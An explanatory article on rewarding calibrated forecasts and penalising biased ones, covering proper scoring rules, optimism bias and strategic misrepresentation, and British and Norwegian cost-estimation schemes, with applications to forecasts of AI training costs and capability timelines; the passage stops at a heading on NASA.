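# Incentives and penalties for calibrated forecasts of AI training costs and capability timelines

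## Calibration, scoring rules and the reasons estimates are biased

Most forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) concern costs or dates. A cost forecast estimates the price of training a model, which means running the long computation that sets the model's internal numbers from data. A capability timeline gives a date, or a range of dates, by which AI systems will be able to do a specified task, such as writing a program that would take a skilled engineer a week. Regulators use these forecasts to decide which models to watch, investors to decide what to fund, and safety researchers to judge how long they have. Many forecasters also benefit from erring in a particular direction.

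In other fields, governments, courts and researchers have required forecasters to state how unsure they are, paid them for being right, and punished them for deliberately skewing their figures. Whether these measures improve forecasts depends on what counts as a better forecast, which statisticians have worked out in some detail. It also depends on why forecasts go wrong, which researchers who study large building projects have argued about for more than twenty years.

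### Ranges, calibration and sharpness

A point estimate is a single number, such as a training cost of $100 million. A prediction interval is a range with a probability attached, such as an 80% chance that the cost will fall between $70 million and $180 million.

A single number doesn't show what the forecaster meant by it. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, quotes a complaint by Engelberg, Manski and Williams that people who must give a "best prediction" may report the average of the outcomes they think possible, the median (the figure they think as likely to prove too low as too high), or some other point, and nobody tells them which to choose. The choice matters a good deal for costs because a project can overrun by far more than it can underrun. The average therefore usually sits above the median, and two forecasters with the same beliefs can publish different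 numbers.

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so about 80% of the events they give an 80% chance happen. Sharpness is how narrow or decisive a forecast is, whether or not it proves right. Anyone can judge sharpness from the forecast alone, but judging calibration requires a fair number of outcomes. A single failed 80% forecast is almost no evidence of poor calibration. Even ten forecasts provide little evidence, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 80% to ten independent events will see six or fewer of them happen about one time in eight.

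Forecasts can also be well calibrated without being informative. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning will be calibrated over the long run, but the forecasts won't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated such a forecaster, which they called the climatological forecaster. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew a random number to represent the current state of the atmosphere, then drew an outcome scattered around it. The ideal forecaster saw the first number and used it, while the climatological forecaster ignored it and gave the same long-run distribution every time. A standard graphical check of calibration could not distinguish the two, and it also passed two other forecasters whom the researchers had deliberately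 given errors.

Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, advise seeking the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated. They count a method as sharp if its intervals are shorter on average than those a naive forecaster would give from the long-run record alone.

### Scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) set out the theory of proper scoring rules in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. They treat scores as rewards, so higher is better, while most of the recent literature treats them as penalties, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). Penalties are easier to follow in examples.

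The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that does not. Take someone who believes an event has a 70% chance. If they say 70%, they face a penalty of 0.09 with probability 0.7 and a penalty of 0.49 with probability 0.3, which comes to 0.21 on average. If they say 90%, the possible penalties are 0.01 and 0.81, and the average is 0.25. In general, a person who believes p and says q expects a penalty of

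p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term is the uncertainty in the event itself, and no choice of words will shift it. The second is the price of saying something other than what one believes. (Gneiting and Raftery add up the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every figure and changes nothing else.)

It is easy to design a rule that looks just as sensible but rewards overconfidence. If the penalty is the gap between forecast and outcome, rather than the square of that gap, the same person expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so they do better by claiming a certainty they do not have. Gneiting and Raftery find the same fault in the equivalent rule for continuous quantities, though they grant that it has some intuitive appeal.

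The Brier score, where lower is better, also penalizes a forecaster who says 30% every morning in a place where it rains on 30% of days. That forecaster averages 0.21 a day. Another forecaster who can sort the days into two equal groups, with a 10% chance of rain in one and a 50% chance in the other, is equally well calibrated but averages 0.17.

Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.61 for reporting 70% and 0.76 for reporting 90%. The logarithmic and Brier rules diverge at the extremes. If a forecaster gives 99% to an event that fails to occur, the penalty is 0.98 under Brier and 4.6 under the logarithmic rule. At 99.9%, the Brier penalty hardly changes, while the logarithmic one rises to 6.9. A forecaster who claims certainty and is wrong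 receives an infinite logarithmic penalty, which no later forecasts can offset. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, considered this a defect for an app that trains people in calibration, because one terrible answer can outweigh hundreds of good ones and leave the user with little reason to continue. It may be a merit for forecasts of rare disasters, where the difference between one chance in a hundred and one in a thousand is what matters.

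The interval score penalizes a forecast range by its width plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome misses it, where α is the probability left outside the range. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2 and the multiplier is 10. Suppose two forecasters give 80% intervals for the year in which an AI system first passes some examination, and the answer turns out to be 2034. The range 2028 to 2032 receives a penalty of 4 for its width and 20 for missing by two years, 24 in total. The range 2027 to 2036 contains the answer, so its penalty is just its width, 9. If the answer had been 2031, both ranges would have contained it, and the narrower one would have had the lower penalty, 4 compared with 9.

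With this multiplier, forecasters can expect their best score when they report their honest range. Moving the top of the range up by a year adds one penalty point for certain and removes ten if the outcome lies beyond the new top, so the move improves the expected score as long as the forecaster sees more than a 10% chance of that. The same holds at the bottom, so the best range leaves a 10% chance on either side, which makes it the 80% interval requested.

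Gneiting and Raftery also show that coverage and average width, taken separately, are not enough to judge interval forecasts. They tested three methods for producing 95% intervals on 100,000 simulated forecasts of a series with changing volatility. All three methods produced intervals that contained the outcome 95% of the time, to within a tenth of a percentage point. The method with the narrowest intervals on average scored worse than one that followed the volatility (10.64 against 9.55, where lower is better), because its intervals shrank to a single point just when the series was most volatile. The third method, which gave the same interval every time, scored 16.09.

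A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts, but it does not ensure that forecasters do much research. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, study a forecaster who must state the chance that a biased coin will land heads tomorrow, knows nothing about the bias, and can pay to flip the coin today. The forecaster can honestly answer one half without flipping it. Every proper rule draws out the forecaster's true belief, but the rules differ in how many flips they make worth buying. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty falls from 0.25 with no flips to 0.222 after one and 0.208 after two. If a flip costs the equivalent of 0.02, the forecaster buys one and stops. Doubling every score keeps the rule proper and makes more flips worth buying, so the size of the stakes matters as well as the formula. The stakes matter for forecasts of training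 costs because estimating them from chip prices, electricity bills and leaked schedules takes far more work than flipping a coin.

### Lopsided penalties

Outside the laboratory, the penalties for underestimates and overestimates are seldom equal. A minister faces an inquiry if a railway runs over budget but gets good publicity if it comes in under budget. What should a forecaster report if the penalty is a for each unit of underestimate and b for each unit of overestimate?

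Consider raising the estimate by one small unit. If the true figure turns out higher, the forecaster saves a; if it turns out lower, the forecaster loses b. Raising the estimate therefore pays until

a × (chance that the outcome is higher) = b × (chance that the outcome is lower).

The two chances add up to one, so the chance of a lower outcome at the stopping point is a/(a+b), and the best report is that quantile of the forecaster's beliefs. This is the median if the penalties are equal. If underestimates are penalized four times as heavily as overestimates, it is the 80th percentile, the figure that the forecaster thinks the outcome has an 80% chance of being at or below. Gneiting gives the general form of this result, which statisticians have known since the 1960s.

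A forecaster might think a training run has a 50% chance of costing more than $100 million and a 20% chance of costing more than $150 million. Under the 4 to 1 penalty, the forecaster sincerely reports $150 million, and a reader who takes this for the median will overestimate the forecaster's true median by 50%. If overestimates carry no penalty, the best report is the highest figure the forecaster can imagine, so a one-sided penalty replaces a bias towards low figures with a bias towards high ones.

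Lopsided penalties can still be appropriate. A treasury that would rather hold spare money than run out may want the 80th percentile, in which case it should ask for the 80th percentile. Gneiting recommends telling forecasters the scoring formula in advance or naming the quantity they are to report. His simulation shows what happens when forecasters are told neither. A statistician who knew exactly how a volatile asset price behaved forecast its average each day, an "optimist" always said 5, and a "pessimist" always said 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician won on squared error, as she should have. The pessimist beat her narrowly on average absolute error and by a factor of eighteen on percentage error.

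The percentage result matters for costs because people habitually express cost errors as percentages of the actual figure. A forecast that is too low can be wrong by at most 100% of the outcome, while one that is ten times too high is wrong by 900%, so forecasters graded this way have an incentive to guess low. In three of the four business surveys that Gneiting collects, between 44% and 52% of respondents used percentage error.

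Forecasters also gain or lose from their forecasts in ways that no scoring rule covers. A project's promoter might pay $1 for every $1 million by which the estimate misses, in either direction, but also gain 60 cents for every $1 million taken off the estimate, because cheaper projects win approval. By the same reasoning as before, the promoter's best report then drops from the median to the 20th percentile. Once the outside gain reaches $1, the penalty no longer deters underestimates, and the promoter does best with the lowest figure anyone will believe. With a 60-cent gain, an enforcer could make the median the best report again by raising the penalty for underestimates to $2.20, but would have to know the size of the gain to set that penalty.

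### Optimism and misrepresentation

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) sorts the causes of forecasting error into bad luck, honest mistakes and deception. Managers usually blame bad luck, which is the easiest of the three to rule out across many projects. If estimates were honest medians, about half of all projects would overrun them, but the article cites a study of major projects in 20 countries in which nine out of ten overran.

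Optimism bias is sincere but systematic underestimation of cost, time or difficulty. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report an experiment in which psychology students predicted when they would finish their honours theses. The students took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted, though they were asked for realistic dates and it was already late in the year. Underestimating had no obvious benefit for them. Strategic misrepresentation is deliberately skewing an estimate to win approval, money or attention. In *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2021) describes a consultant asking an engineer why cost estimates were always too low. The engineer replied that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

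An estimate can be too low because of both deliberate understatement and honest error. The Sydney Opera House had an initial budget of 7 million Australian dollars and cost 102 million, an overrun of about 1,400%. Kim Utzon, the architect's son, said the published budget was set for political reasons at about an eighth of the real one, and that the overrun against the real budget was only 100%. He was defending his father, and his figures are rough. If he is right, most of the 1,400% overrun was not a forecasting error, but the real budget was still only about half the final cost.

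Optimism bias and strategic misrepresentation are hard to tell apart from outside because, as *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) notes, both produce inaccurate forecasts and inflated benefit-cost ratios. Researchers have tried to separate them by asking whether forecasters learn. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002) argues that honest optimists would notice their overruns and correct for them, so estimates would improve over the years. It found that costs were still systematically underestimated, and therefore rejects optimism as the main cause. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who did much to establish optimism bias, and Dan Lovallo replied in 2003 that this inference assumes experts learn from their own and other people's mistakes, which they saw several reasons to doubt.

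Flyvbjerg and Kahneman later discussed the question and agreed that both optimism and misrepresentation bias estimates. Sincere optimism explains most of the error when the stakes are low and nobody is pressing for a particular answer. When a minister or chief executive is determined to have the project, misrepresentation explains most of it, though optimism still contributes. This compromise is reasonable, but it is based on where the pressures lie and offers no test for any single estimate.

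The argument from learning is weaker still for AI. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) allows that optimism would be a credible explanation if the forecasters were novices, estimating for the first or second time. Road builders are experienced, but people who forecast the arrival of human-level AI get far less practice. Although some early predictions have expired and failed, a forecaster who names a date decades away may see only one or two of their own come due in a career. A persistent bias in the dates would therefore be weak evidence of bad faith.

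The direction of bias is also harder to guess for AI than for trams. A tram promoter always wants a low cost estimate. For AI, we can only infer the likely bias from who stands to gain, which doesn't prove that anyone has skewed a forecast. A developer gains from a low figure if it wants to look efficient, or if a law places duties on models above a certain cost. The same developer gains from a high figure when it is raising money or wants rivals to think competing is too expensive. Sellers of chips and data centres gain when everyone expects costs to climb. Short timelines help companies selling shares on their future prospects, campaigners who want regulation now, and researchers seeking grants for safety work. Long timelines help companies that want legislators to wait, and critics who have staked their reputations on AI being overrated. A fixed penalty for underestimates might suit tram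 forecasts, but for AI it would make some forecasts more accurate and others less.

A forecaster can also slant a cost figure without saying anything false, by choosing which of two legitimate numbers to publish. The final training run cost covers only the computation that produces the released model. The development cost also includes experiments, failed runs and research staff, and can be several times as high.

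### A duty, a reward and a sanction

The remedies for all this come down to three instruments, and they differ most in what an enforcer has to be able to see.

A duty to state uncertainty is the easiest to enforce, because an official can check on the day a forecast appears whether it contains a range, a probability for the range and a definition of the quantity. But a training cost estimate of "between $1 million and $100 billion" would comply, and so would a range that is much too narrow, which is the more common fault in experiments. The official can measure calibration only after enough outcomes are known.

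To reward accuracy, someone must record the forecast beforehand, set the rules for settling it, and learn the outcome while the reward still matters to the forecaster. A forecast of a training run's cost can meet these conditions if the company's accounts eventually disclose the figure, but a forecast for 2050 cannot. Researchers have proposed methods for scoring answers nobody can yet check, but these are substitutes and have their own problems. The reward must also track the score, because a prize for first place alone distorts forecasts even when the underlying scoring rule is proper. Whoever pays the reward doesn't need to know the forecaster's motives, since a sincere optimist and a liar who give the same forecast receive the same bad score. The liar may decide that lying loses too much of the reward, whereas the optimist already believes the forecast and can only learn from the score,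 if it arrives in time.

A sanction for bias requires the most proof, because a single missed forecast does not show bias. One kind of proof is a pattern of errors, all on one side, across many forecasts by the same person or firm. This rules out luck but leaves open whether the cause was optimism or deliberate distortion. The other kind is evidence of what the forecaster believed, such as an internal estimate that differs from the published one. *Survival of the Unfittest* treats intent as the key question for any charge of misrepresentation. If an enforcer ignores intent and fines every underestimate, the penalty is lopsided and forecasters will pad their figures. Requiring proof of intent will spare sincere optimists, and probably also promoters who were careful never to write down the real number.

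Unlike the other evidence, evidence of belief does not depend on the outcome. If a company's board papers put some capability in 2040 but its prospectus gives 2030, a court can compare the two without waiting to see which date was right.

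## Reference-class forecasting in British transport projects

Since 2003 the British government has required planners of large public projects to correct their cost estimates for optimism. In transport, they do this by reference-class forecasting, which means forecasting from the recorded outcomes of similar past projects instead of from the details of the plan. They raise the estimate by a percentage that reflects how far those projects overran. The percentage is the same whether the planners were sincerely optimistic or lying, so nobody has to work out which.

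The idea came from Kahneman's work with his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky. A planner who takes what Kahneman called the inside view of a tram line adds up the costs of the track, stations and vehicles, then adds an allowance for surprises. Taking the outside view means comparing what earlier lines cost with what their planners had forecast.

The British government soon required the outside view in project appraisals. In 2002 the consultancy Mott MacDonald reviewed 50 large British public projects for the Treasury and found that their capital costs had exceeded the estimates by 38% on average. The next year, the Treasury issued guidance telling appraisers to adjust explicitly for optimism, using data from past projects where they had it. The Department for Transport then hired Flyvbjerg to work out the percentage adjustments for roads, railways, bridges and tunnels. According to Park's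 *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (2021), the requirement covered Department projects above £5 million. The Department's guidance for people preparing transport schemes, *TAG A1.2 Cost Estimation*, still has a section on optimism bias.

### Overruns in 258 projects

For *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl had already collected data on 258 transport projects in 20 countries, worth $90 billion in all. They compared each project's final construction cost with the estimate at the time of the decision to build, adjusting for inflation. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of projects, and the average overrun was 28%. Rail projects overran by 45% on average, bridges and tunnels by 34%, and roads by 20%.

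This study attributed cost underestimates to lying rather than error, partly because estimates had not improved over the years. It found no significant trend among the 111 projects with known decision dates. But the overruns varied so widely that a test on a sample of this size could easily miss a modest improvement.

Their evidence about motives is more direct, but there is much less of it. American cities compete for limited federal rail grants, while states receive most highway money by formula. The researchers speculate that this difference may explain why road estimates are less biased than rail estimates. In the 1980s Martin Wachs interviewed American transit planners and officials, who repeatedly told him they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors, but he had few cases and called most of his evidence circumstantial. The company behind the Channel Tunnel told investors in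 1987 that 10% would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs, but the tunnel cost twice the forecast.

An overrun rate of 86% can arise without lying, because a planner may estimate what a project will cost if everything goes according to plan, and almost any project will exceed that. The World Bank found this practice common enough to name it the EGAP principle, for "everything goes according to plan". Whether such an estimate deceives anyone depends on how the planner describes it. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl acknowledged that they had not proved conclusively that lying was the main cause, but they went on to call for penalties.

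### From past overruns to a budget

*Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg 2004) turns the outside view into a set of steps. The planner first chooses a class of finished projects that is broad enough for meaningful statistics and narrow enough for the projects to be comparable. The planner then calculates each project's overrun as a percentage of its estimate and ranks the overruns.

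Next, whoever is paying decides what chance of overrunning they can accept. If that chance is r, the uplift u is the overrun that a share 1 − r of the past projects stayed at or below, and

budget = estimate × (1 + u).

For rail, Flyvbjerg used 46 projects from Europe and North America. Half had overrun by 40% or less, 80% by 57% or less, and 90% by 68% or less. Suppose planners estimate that a new metro line will cost £300 million. A funder content with an even chance of overrunning would budget £420 million. One that wants an 80% chance of staying within budget would need £471 million, and one that wants 90% would need £504 million. (The guidance works through the same example but gives £504 million for the 80% level, apparently by mistake.)

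Moving from a 50% chance to an 80% chance therefore adds £51 million to the budget. Flyvbjerg recommends the 50% level for funders who can tolerate the risk, or who have many projects and can cover the overrun on one with savings on another. For a single project with no other source of money, he recommends 80% to 90%. Norway, whose rules have been in place longer, uses 50% and 85%.

Planners usually feel that their project is better managed than those in the reference class. Flyvbjerg's guidance allows a smaller uplift only if there is firm evidence of this, because the uplift is meant to correct for that feeling.

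### The Edinburgh tram

In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) presented what he called the first practical use of the method, a cost forecast for the proposed Line 2 of the Edinburgh tram. In 2004, planners expected the line to cost £320 million. The comparison class was again 46 rail projects, for which the guidance gives uplifts of 40% at the 50% level and 57% at the 80% level. The amount these uplifts add depends on how much of the £320 million was already an allowance for risk. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recount that the forecast led to a re-evaluation of the proposed line.

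The forecast for Line 2 was never tested against a final cost, because Edinburgh did not build the line as planned in 2004. The city later built a tram, and the project led to a public inquiry. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* reviews how the project's managers handled risk in the business cases of 2005 and 2007, and finds their approach generally similar to that of comparable projects at the time. The managers also used quantitative risk analysis, in which a team lists what might go wrong, gives each item a probability and a cost, and combines them. According to the report, this seems to have increased the optimism bias instead of reducing it. This is plausible because a project team's list of risks is still an inside view, and attaching probabilities to it doesn't add the risks that the team left out.

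### What happened after 2004

The Department commissioned Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy whose database incorporates Flyvbjerg's, to revise the uplifts. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) presents the results, which draw on far more projects in each class than before.

| Type of project | Projects, 2004 | 50% level | 80% level | Projects, 2020 | 50% level | 80% level |
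|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% | 355 | 19% | 60% |
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% | 977 | 16% | 47% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% | 117 | 20% | 62% |

The rail uplift at the 50% level fell by half, most likely because the new class contains different railways. The drop doesn't show that rail forecasts improved after 2004, since the rail projects in the new class date from 1964 to 2011 and many are older than the method. Oxford Global Projects also removed contingency (money set aside for surprises) from the original estimates, but that by itself should have made the overruns look larger.

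The consultancy also calculated uplifts for earlier stages of planning. For rail, the 50% uplift was 19% at every stage, while the 80% uplift fell from 121% at the first outline to 60% at the final business case. Planning therefore reduced the risk of a very large overrun but not the bias in the typical project's estimate. In *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*, De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021) were unsure about the constant 50% uplift, because De Reyck's earlier data on British rail led them to expect the median to change.

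De Reyck and colleagues found the work rigorous on the whole but could not repeat the calculations because the data were confidential. They also asked for a comparison of the method's predictions since 2004 with what projects actually cost. The Department still had no such comparison after 16 years.

Park studied 39 British transport projects that each cost over $100 million, won government approval after 2003 and finished before 2019. She compared their average overrun of 5% with the 38% that Mott MacDonald reported for earlier projects, and concluded that reference-class forecasting had worked as intended.

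The fall from 38% to 5% exaggerates the improvement. Mott MacDonald's 50 projects covered public procurement in general, while 35 of Park's 39 were road projects, which overrun less. Mott MacDonald also seems to have measured overruns from an earlier stage of planning, when estimates are rougher. Flyvbjerg's 2004 guidance gives this as the main reason Mott MacDonald's figures were higher than his own. Park measures from construction approval and includes contingency in the estimate.

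The 20% average overrun in the 2002 study is a fairer starting point for roads. A road that costs 20% more than an uncorrected estimate costs about 4% more than the same estimate with the 15% uplift added. The British roads Park studied overran by 4.7% on average, so the uplift alone could account for the result, without any change in how planners estimate or contractors build.

The correction would still be useful because the estimates would no longer be systematically low. They would not be more precise, however, because the correction raises every estimate by the same proportion and leaves the differences between projects unchanged. Overruns on the British roads Park studied have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 40 percentage points, compared with 30 in the 2002 study, and range from 31% under budget to 176% over.

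Park also compared Britain with the United States, where 68 large projects had used simulations of their own risks instead of a reference class. British budgets were set to have a 50% chance of being enough, and 62% of projects stayed within them. American budgets were set to have a 70% chance, but only 53% of projects stayed within them. The American shortfall is too large to attribute to chance. The British result is consistent with good calibration, because if each of the 39 British projects had an even chance of staying within budget, a result at least this good would occur about one time in ten. But the two countries differ in more than their forecasting methods, and Park's sample leaves out cancelled projects, which may include some of the worst.

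*The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* (Themsen, 2019) follows a 23.6 billion kroner project to replace all of Denmark's railway signals. The project missed its objectives even though its planners had used reference-class forecasting. Themsen concludes that the method fails to make estimates more accurate, but one missed forecast is too little evidence for that conclusion.

### Which projects count as similar

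The uplift added to a cost estimate depends on the project's reference class, so a planner who can choose the class can raise or lower the estimate. Flyvbjerg's guidance classes guided buses as roads if they run on rubber wheels and as railways if they run on tracks. At the 80% level, a £100 million scheme becomes £132 million as a road and £157 million as a railway. Flyvbjerg grouped trams with railways as a matter of judgement, because he had too little data to test whether their costs overrun in the same way.

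He answered this objection by fixing the classes in advance, so that individual planners have little to choose, and by pooling projects only where statistical tests found no difference between them. These tests are weak when there are few projects. Only three of the 46 rail projects were British, so no test could have shown much about whether British railways are typical. De Reyck and colleagues raised the same concern about the 2020 revision. Its six British bridges and tunnels imply an uplift of 107% at the 80% level, compared with 62% for the whole international class. For a tunnel estimated at £300 million, the budget would be £621 million using the British figure and £486 million using the international one. Oxford Global Projects found the gap statistically insignificant and recommended the international figure. It had little alternative with only six British projects, but the tunnel's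 funders would still want to know that the British record was worse.

### Overrun since when

The size of an overrun also depends on which estimate is used. The Suez Canal cost 20 times its earliest estimate but three times the estimate from the year before construction began. Critics of the 2002 study say that estimates at the decision to build are necessarily rough, and that projects often change afterwards. Los Angeles, for instance, added better level crossings, pavements and fences to a light rail line after the original estimate, so the final cost was for a safer line than planned. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui revived the dispute in 2018 with an article in whose title they described the case for systematic underestimation as "plausible untruths".

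Flyvbjerg has continued to measure cost overruns from the estimate made at the decision to build. With Holm and Buhl, he argued that only this estimate could have informed the decision, and that estimates that were merely rough would err in both directions. They also suspected that promoters deliberately leave safety and environmental work out of the estimate and add it once the project is under way.

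Each side's starting point suits a different question. A legislator checking whether the vote to build was well informed should start from the figure available at the vote. Someone judging the engineers should start later and exclude the cost of features that nobody had asked for at the time. A forecaster can't know which features a city will add, but can learn from past projects that cities usually add some. This supports Flyvbjerg's starting point for calculating uplifts, but it gives less support to his claim about lying, since an overrun caused by a real change of mind is not evidence of deceit.

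Mixing up the starting points can also inflate a budget. The 2020 revision gives an average overrun of 30% for rail at the final business case, while the Department's guidance at the time recommended an uplift of only 4%. De Reyck and colleagues explain that the 4% applied to an estimate that already included the results of a risk analysis, whereas the 30% applies to the bare estimate. If the risk analysis adds 25% to a bare estimate of £300 million, both methods give £390 million. A planner who added the 30% on top of the risk analysis would budget £488 million, counting much of the same risk twice.

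De Reyck's 2015 rail study for the Department for Transport favoured dropping uplifts at later stages and relying on risk analysis, which had produced quite accurate forecasts at Network Rail, the owner of Britain's railway tracks. The department's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* put the average escalation at only 7% once existing uplifts and contingencies were included. The Edinburgh experience is a reason to be cautious about dropping the outside check altogether. Oxford Global Projects suggests doing both calculations and treating a large gap between them as a warning that the team may have misjudged its risks.

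### When everyone knows the uplift

If a project's managers know they have £471 million, they have less reason to build it for £420 million. Flyvbjerg saw this risk in 2004 and recommended pairing the uplifts with incentives to control costs, such as making local authorities pay part of any overrun. TransportXtra's *Rethink optimism bias, say actuaries* (2017) reported that the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries objected to the size of the allowances because they could distort comparisons between projects.

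The median British project in Park's sample finished 5% under budget, which suggests that managers do not simply spend whatever they have. But the objection is that those projects would have cost even less with smaller budgets, and her results can't show whether that is true.

A promoter can also cancel the uplift in advance. If the Department is going to add 57%, a promoter who wants the final figure to be £300 million can submit an estimate of £191 million. Data on past overruns can't correct for this, because they reflect how far promoters shaded their estimates before there was an uplift to cancel. Kahneman told Park that the method corrects for deliberate misrepresentation as well as optimism if an independent agency does the checking. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also say it works against both, but by Park's account, Flyvbjerg thought in 2006 that it had low potential where political pressure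 was the main cause of error. An independent agency could notice that £191 million was far too little for a metro line of that length, but only by examining the plan itself, which the outside view was meant to avoid.

### How much history the method needs

Flyvbjerg thought that a reference class normally needs at least ten projects. Oxford Global Projects considers fewer than 20 too few and 20 to 30 enough, though De Reyck and colleagues wanted better evidence for that. With ten projects, the two largest overruns determine the 80% uplift. Even with Flyvbjerg's 46 railways, treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the 57% uplift runs from about 50% to 70%.

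The projects must also be finished, and someone must have kept the original estimate and the final cost, in comparable prices and covering the same items. Even governments can lack these records. Park could not examine individual British projects from before 2003 because officials keep such records for only about six years, so she relied on Mott MacDonald's averages. Managers with bad overruns may also be reluctant to share their figures, which is why Flyvbjerg suspected that his uplifts were too low.

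New technologies have the least history to draw on. In *Survival of the Unfittest*, Flyvbjerg concedes that a suitable reference class is harder to find for them but argues that they stand to gain most from an outside view. A reference class of AI training runs would need budgets set before the runs and costs recorded afterwards, and developers seldom publish either.

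## Compulsory confidence levels in Norwegian public projects and at NASA

The uplift rule requires only a single corrected figure from British transport planners, but Norway and NASA also require a probability. A large Norwegian state project normally gets a budget with an 85% chance of being enough, and a large NASA project should get one that gives it a 70% chance of meeting both its cost and its launch date. Dozens of projects have finished under these rules, so we can check the percentages against final costs.

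### Norway's two budgets

After a run of scandals over large public investments in the 1980s and 1990s, the Norwegian government commissioned a study, which found that 8 of 11 projects had overrun. Since 2000, outside consultants have checked the cost estimates of large projects before parliament votes on them. The checks first applied to projects of at least 500 million kroner. The threshold is now 1 billion, or 300 million for digital projects, according to *Statens prosjektmodell*, a guide by the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU).

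Odeck, Welde and Volden (2015), in *The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns*, describe how a review works. The Ministry of Finance chooses the consultants by competition and bars any who have already worked on the project. The agency gives them a complete cost estimate, a management plan and a comparison of at least two ways of contracting the work. The consultants examine these documents, judge how uncertain the cost is, and produce their own estimate. Their fee averages about 2.1 million kroner, or 0.1% of the project's median cost estimate, according to the Norwegian government (2016).

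Both the agency and the consultants estimate a P50, the cost the project has a 50% chance of staying within, and a P85, the cost it has an 85% chance of staying within. The agency has to manage the project within roughly the P50 and needs its ministry's consent to spend more. Parliament approves a higher figure, the cost frame. Under the Norwegian government's *The State Project Model*, the frame is normally the P85 minus the cost of the features on a "reduction list", which the agency could drop if money ran short.

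Suppose a road has a P50 of 1 billion kroner, a P85 of 1.2 billion and a reduction list worth 50 million. Parliament approves 1.15 billion, but the road agency starts with 1 billion. The remaining 150 million covers bad luck, and the project's managers can't spend it without permission. This partly addresses the objection to British uplifts that managers will spend any extra money they have.

### What Norwegian projects cost in the end

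Samset and Volden made the first count in 2013. Of 40 finished road, rail, defence, computing and construction projects, 32 stayed within parliament's cost frame. Final costs were spread evenly above and below the expected cost, so the central estimates were not systematically low.

That count had no comparison group, but Odeck and colleagues supplied one for roads. They compared 22 reviewed projects with 18 of similar size that the road authority had estimated between 1993 and 1999, before the scheme. Of the earlier projects, 72% exceeded the estimate, and the average overrun was 13%. Of the reviewed projects, 27% exceeded it, and the average project finished 11% below. A shift that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

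Even if the fall in overruns was not due to chance, the scheme may not have caused all of it. Overruns did not improve on roads costing less than 100 million kroner, which suggests that the scheme made a difference to large projects. But they also fell on roads above that cost that were still too small for compulsory review. Odeck and colleagues attribute this to a spillover from the scheme, since the road authority uses the same estimating procedure for all its larger projects. Alternatively, the authority may have been improving anyway. Odeck had suggested in 2014 that reorganization within the authority might explain better results on large projects, and Norway's auditor general had been pressing the authority about overruns for years.

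The earlier estimates may also have meant something different. The study measures both groups against what it calls the P85, without explaining how the road authority arrived at a P85 before the scheme existed. If the old estimates were closer to medians, some of the improvement came simply from asking parliament for more money. (The Ministry of Finance, which oversees the scheme, also funds the research programme that paid for the study.)

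Odeck and colleagues conclude that the road authority now inflates its estimates to avoid overruns, and that the consultants are more accurate because the average project finished only 3% below their figures. Neither conclusion follows if the estimates are P85s, because a P85 should be higher than the final cost in most cases. The final costs of the reviewed roads had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, so a well-calibrated P85 would leave the average project about 18% under its frame. The average project actually finished 11% under, which suggests that the frames were slightly too low. By the same reasoning, the consultants' P85s would have been even further too low, and the authority's larger margin was better.

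### The estimates parliament never votes on

Consultants review the budget at the end of planning, when politicians may already have committed themselves. Welde, Odeck and Saxebol (2015) found that cost estimates for Norwegian roads typically grew by 30% to 50% between the early phase and approval, then hardly at all. A road first estimated at 1 billion kroner might reach parliament at 1.4 billion and cost 1.4 billion to build. It would have no overrun by the scheme's measure, but anyone who preferred it to a rival road at the start relied on an estimate that was much too low. *Cost escalations in the front-end of projects* (2017) raises the possibility that such errors lead governments to choose the wrong projects.

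Norway responded in 2005 by having outside consultants also review the choice of concept before the cabinet lets detailed planning begin. The government later added a cost target for the early phase and a log of changes. Welde, Aass and Haaskjold's *Kostnadskontroll i prosjekters tidligfase* examines both. The log could help to separate cost growth due to added features from cost growth due to a bad first estimate, a distinction never settled in British and American disputes over rail costs.

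### How NASA arrives at 70%

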